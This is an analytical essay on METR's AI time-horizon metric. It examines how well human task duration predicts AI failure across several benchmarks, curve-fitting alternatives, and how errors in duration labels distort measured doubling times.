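METR assumes that hard LiveCodeBench problems take humans five times as long as easy ones, or 2.3 doublings. They would have to take about 40 times as long, or 5.3 doublings, for the log odds of success to fall by about 0.6 per doubling, as they do on METR's own tasks. Under METR's assumption, the log odds on LiveCodeBench therefore fall by about 0.6 × 5.3 / 2.3 = 1.4 per doubling, which means each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by about four.

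On LiveCodeBench, human time predicts failure very well, but each doubling of it adds more than twice as much difficulty as on METR's tasks. If a new model's log-odds of success were 1.4 higher than its predecessor's on every task in both suites, its time horizon would double on LiveCodeBench but grow fivefold on METR's tasks.

On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in the two groups last 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.14 in log-odds per doubling of length. METR's method of extrapolation would put the model's success rate below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. That horizon would be a very poor measure of the model's ability, because a slightly different score would change it by many hours.

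METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take more steps. Questions about long videos are usually about as long as questions about short ones, and people with a video player can skip to the parts they need. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and difficulty, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed for each answer. The success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points each time the length of the relevant footage doubled, and the confidence interval included zero. On another benchmark, LongVideoBench, models usually did worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on videos of 15 to 60 seconds.

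These results are evidence against using video length as a substitute for human time, but they don't show that human time itself would fail to track difficulty. METR couldn't find any measured human times, which it notes might have a stronger relationship with difficulty.

Price also failed as a substitute for human time. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with the price a client paid. METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1, which surprised METR because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as HCAST and SWE-bench Verified. A price may also depend on how urgently the client needs the work and how many freelancers want it, neither of which makes the code harder to write. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data and suggests reporting the share of the money a model earns or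 its average score instead.

### Slopes that fade as scores rise

On GPQA Diamond, human time seems to predict GPT-4 Turbo's failures fairly well, but not those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR found that the relationship disappears as models' scores approach the top of the benchmark.

Faulty questions could cause a shallow slope. Suppose 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, equally often for quick questions and slow ones. A system that knows every answer would score 90% at every duration, so its slope would be zero. METR wants to check whether errors in the key explain o3-mini's unusually long horizon and shallow slope. Until somebody does, a shallow slope near the top of a benchmark could mean either that human time no longer predicts whether the system succeeds or that the only questions it still fails are faulty.

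Occasional failures on easy tasks also distort the horizons on METR's own suite. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons with every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

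METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. In METR's tests, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI systems best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information.

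### Office work and computer use

Among large datasets, the weakest relationship between human time and difficulty comes from Mertens and colleagues' study of occupational tasks. GPT-4 selected tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote self-contained examples of each task, each about 150 words long. For each example, five of the study's 41 language models wrote an answer of at most 700 words.

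The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and the researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. The raters gave more than 60,000 scores, and the median duration they reported was 2.75 hours.

Making a task ten times as long lowered the predicted success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The slope was statistically distinguishable from zero in 11 of 22 groups of occupations. Even the steepest slope, for personal care and service, was about 0.12 per doubling, less than half of METR's minimum of 0.25. The slope for computer and mathematical occupations was about 0.09, so the curve is also flat for work close to METR's domain.

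Mertens and colleagues tried to explain why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. Its slope is 0.27 per tenfold increase in time, compared with 1.08 for METR's. METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, and theirs doesn't, but refitting METR's data without the shortest tasks hardly changed the slope, which fell to 0.99. Fitting each language model separately didn't make the curves systematically steeper either.

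Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, because some short tasks would be labelled as long and some long tasks as short. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true duration, and 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of 4. If those errors are log-normal, the median error is a factor of about 1.7 for timed attempts and 2 for estimates. People guessing from a 150-word scenario may well make larger errors, but their median error is probably still below a factor of 5.5.

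Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. Fixing a subtle bug has a definite outcome, and one mistake can ruin the whole attempt, while a plan or a letter can be acceptable in many forms. Their design may also make long tasks easier for the AI system. Writing 700 words doesn't take 25 hours, so a 25-hour task must include a lot of other work, such as gathering facts and consulting colleagues. The AI system gets the facts in the prompt, and the person scoring the answer sees only the text, so the human duration may include work that the system never had to do.

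For computer use, by contrast, human time seems to predict failure about as well as it does for software. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original OSWorld, and completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. The median human time is about two minutes on the original benchmark and 1.6 hours on the new one, a difference of 5.6 doublings. Assigning every task its benchmark's median time gives a slope of about 0.5, close to the average on METR's tasks.

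But the same calculation gives Claude Opus 4.8 a horizon of only about 17 minutes for computer use, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks. The 17-minute figure is rough because the two benchmarks differ in more than length, but it would have to be about 40 times too low to explain the gap.

Within *OSWorld 2.0*, human time is a less reliable guide to how hard a task is for agents. GPT-5.5's success rate barely fell until tasks took more than two and a quarter hours, then dropped suddenly. It succeeded on only 15 of 108 tasks, so the drop could be partly due to chance. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents.

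The agents mostly managed the clicking and the code, but they forgot constraints in the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Noticing a new email adds only a few seconds to the time a person takes, but missing it can make the whole attempt fail. Human time is a good measure of difficulty only when what slows people down also makes AI systems fail.

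| Tasks | Slope per doubling of human time | Odds of success divided by |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | about 1.4 | 4.0 |
| METR's own tasks | about 0.6 | 1.8 |
| OSWorld-Verified to *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 | about 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro (video length) | about 0.14 | 1.15 |
| Occupational tasks, Mertens and colleagues | about 0.08 | 1.08 |

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

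Human time predicts AI success well overall on METR's tasks, but METR assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, because it fits a straight line between the logarithm of human time and the log-odds of success. METR has acknowledged that a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer would be better, and says it chose the simpler formula partly to make the method easy to understand.

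Nguyen and Fithian fitted such a curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their main model estimates each task's difficulty from which systems solve it. A smooth curve shared by all the systems describes how the average difficulty rises with human time. The model also allows tasks from the same family to resemble each other, and individual tasks to be harder or easier than their durations suggest.

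The fitted curve relating human time to difficulty for AI systems is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI systems than a typical 2-minute task. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

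As an invented example, suppose AI ability improves at a steady rate that normally doubles the horizon every four months, but going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only as much difficulty as one doubling does elsewhere. Models would then cross that stretch, which contains 3.9 doublings, in four months. The horizon would double about once a month during the crossing and then return to doubling every four months, even though AI ability had improved at the same rate throughout.

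To test whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the curve and a straight line without a fifth of the task families, then used each to predict the results on the missing tasks. The curve did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from all 26 together. For the strongest systems, the curve and the straight line give nearly the same results.

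Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why the curve is flat there. METR's timing method may contribute, because reading the instructions takes up much of the recorded time on short HCAST tasks. Two tasks that each need four minutes of real work could therefore have recorded times of 5 and 16 minutes, with no reason to expect one to be harder for an AI system.

Human time also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular system. If human time and the system's horizon determined the chance of success on every run, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

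### A general ability score in minutes

Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI system an ability score, which has no unit. When they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The horizons they had calculated from their own curve matched less closely.

METR's published figures are therefore closer to a general score on its task suite than to the durations at which systems succeed half the time. Nguyen and Fithian think such a score is still valuable but shouldn't be called a time horizon if the true relationship is curved.

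The spread of METR's task lengths helps explain the match. The tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, so a system that solved another 6% would gain roughly one doubling, whatever the exact shape of the curve. Any sensible method that uses all the tasks will therefore produce something close to the total score. The flat stretch is short enough to mostly preserve this pattern, but a longer one could break it.

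Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in the current suite. The curve could be flat or steep beyond that point, and fitting a straight line wouldn't reveal which. They also suggest that human time may not be the best scale for robotics.

### Whether any scale has equal steps

Some critics go further and argue that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a temperature scale does, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. A benchmark score only ranks systems. Solving 60% of the tasks is better than solving 50%, but the next ten points may require a much larger or smaller improvement.

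Item response theory converts scores into estimates of ability, but the spacing between those estimates depends on the logistic curve it assumes. That curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same improvement as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve could fit the results about as well and space the systems differently. Even if the spacing were right, it would measure success on these particular tasks, which could be related to general capability in almost any way.

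Critics argue that the time people take grows exponentially with difficulty, so human time may not measure difficulty evenly, even though it has a meaningful zero and real multiples. Psychologists often model the logarithm of the time a person takes as the difficulty of the question minus the person's speed. If that is right, an AI system that improves by equal steps of difficulty will have an exponentially growing time horizon because of how people slow down on harder tasks.

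Treating capability as proportional to METR's time horizon also leads to an odd conclusion. The horizon was about 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the 7.2-hour increase would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

The best reply is that a time horizon can be useful without measuring capability in equal units. It measures the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. People pay for work by the hour, so doubling that length has a practical meaning even if "twice as capable" has none. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that release dates play no part in estimating horizons, so the growth in horizons over time is an observed result. On a logarithmic scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, which is large for one release but not greater than all the earlier growth combined.

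This reply works for describing past progress and ranking systems. It works less well for forecasts, because extending a straight line assumes that future doublings will be as hard to achieve as past ones. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves to METR's data that described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. The objection also rules out treating a jump from 3 to 30 minutes as equal to one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian's results are independent evidence against doing so.

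### Which errors change the doubling time

Errors in the durations affect levels and growth rates very differently. Suppose a benchmark's annotations are related to the true human times by

annotated time = k × (true time)^γ

The constant k makes all durations too long or too short by the same factor. The exponent γ (gamma) stretches the scale if it is above 1 and compresses it if it is below 1. A system whose true horizon is h will have a measured horizon H of k × h^γ, and taking logarithms gives

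log₂ H = log₂ k + γ × log₂ h

Because log₂ k stays the same as models improve, it shifts every horizon without changing the growth rate. The exponent γ multiplies the number of doublings in any period, so the measured doubling time is the true doubling time divided by γ.

If labeled time grows as true time to the power 0.8, a true doubling time of 4 months appears as 5 months. If one-minute tasks are labeled correctly, a 16-hour task gets a label of about 4 hours. This error could easily go unnoticed in a suite with few measured times for long tasks.

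| Error in the durations | γ | A true doubling time of 4 months appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Every duration twice as long as it should be | 1 | 4 months |
| Long tasks increasingly underestimated | 0.8 | 5 months |
| Estimates span three doublings where the true times span five | 0.6 | 6.7 months |
| SWE-bench Verified's labels, if its easiest tasks really take 33 minutes | about 2.6 | 1.5 months |

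Real errors in the time labels rarely follow one exponent over the whole range of task lengths. The measured doubling time depends mainly on how the errors change across the durations that the best models pass through during the period studied. For models that already work at ten hours, the labels on five-minute tasks have almost no effect on the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 and doubling times by less than 10%, which agrees with this derivation. In the formula, a change of less than 10% in the doubling time corresponds to an exponent between about 0.91 and 1.11, so the errors at one minute and at 16 hours differed by no more than a factor of about two.

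ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners had attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If stronger baseliners did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and the exponent is below 1. For example, if the people who did 16-hour tasks were 2.3 times as fast as those who did one-minute tasks, the true range of 9.9 doublings would appear as 8.7. A true doubling time of 4 months would then appear as almost 4.6 months, so AI progress would be faster than METR's figures suggest.

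Random errors can bias the trend in the other direction, because the longest task durations tend to be overestimates. METR added more random error to the durations, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that correcting for the errors would lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to one of 60%. A simpler check, capping task durations at eight hours, lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

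If the newest model's horizon should be 30% lower and the horizon of a model from two years earlier is correct, six apparent doublings become about five and a half. The doubling time would then be 4.4 months instead of 4. Stronger baseliners would change it by about as much in the opposite direction.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models' time horizons doubled every 3.6 months across METR's old and new tasks. Faster doubling makes an error in the measured horizon matter less for forecasts. At this rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by just over four months, compared with more than eight at METR's original doubling time of 207 days.

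The growth rate is more sensitive to any mismatch between the old and new durations. Suppose growth is measured over one year, using the old tasks at the start and the new ones at the end, and the new tasks' durations are twice as long as they should be. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months gives 3.3 doublings in that year, but one of them would come from the change of tasks, so the true doubling time would be about 5.1 months. If the new durations were instead half as long as they should be, the true doubling time would be about 2.8 months.
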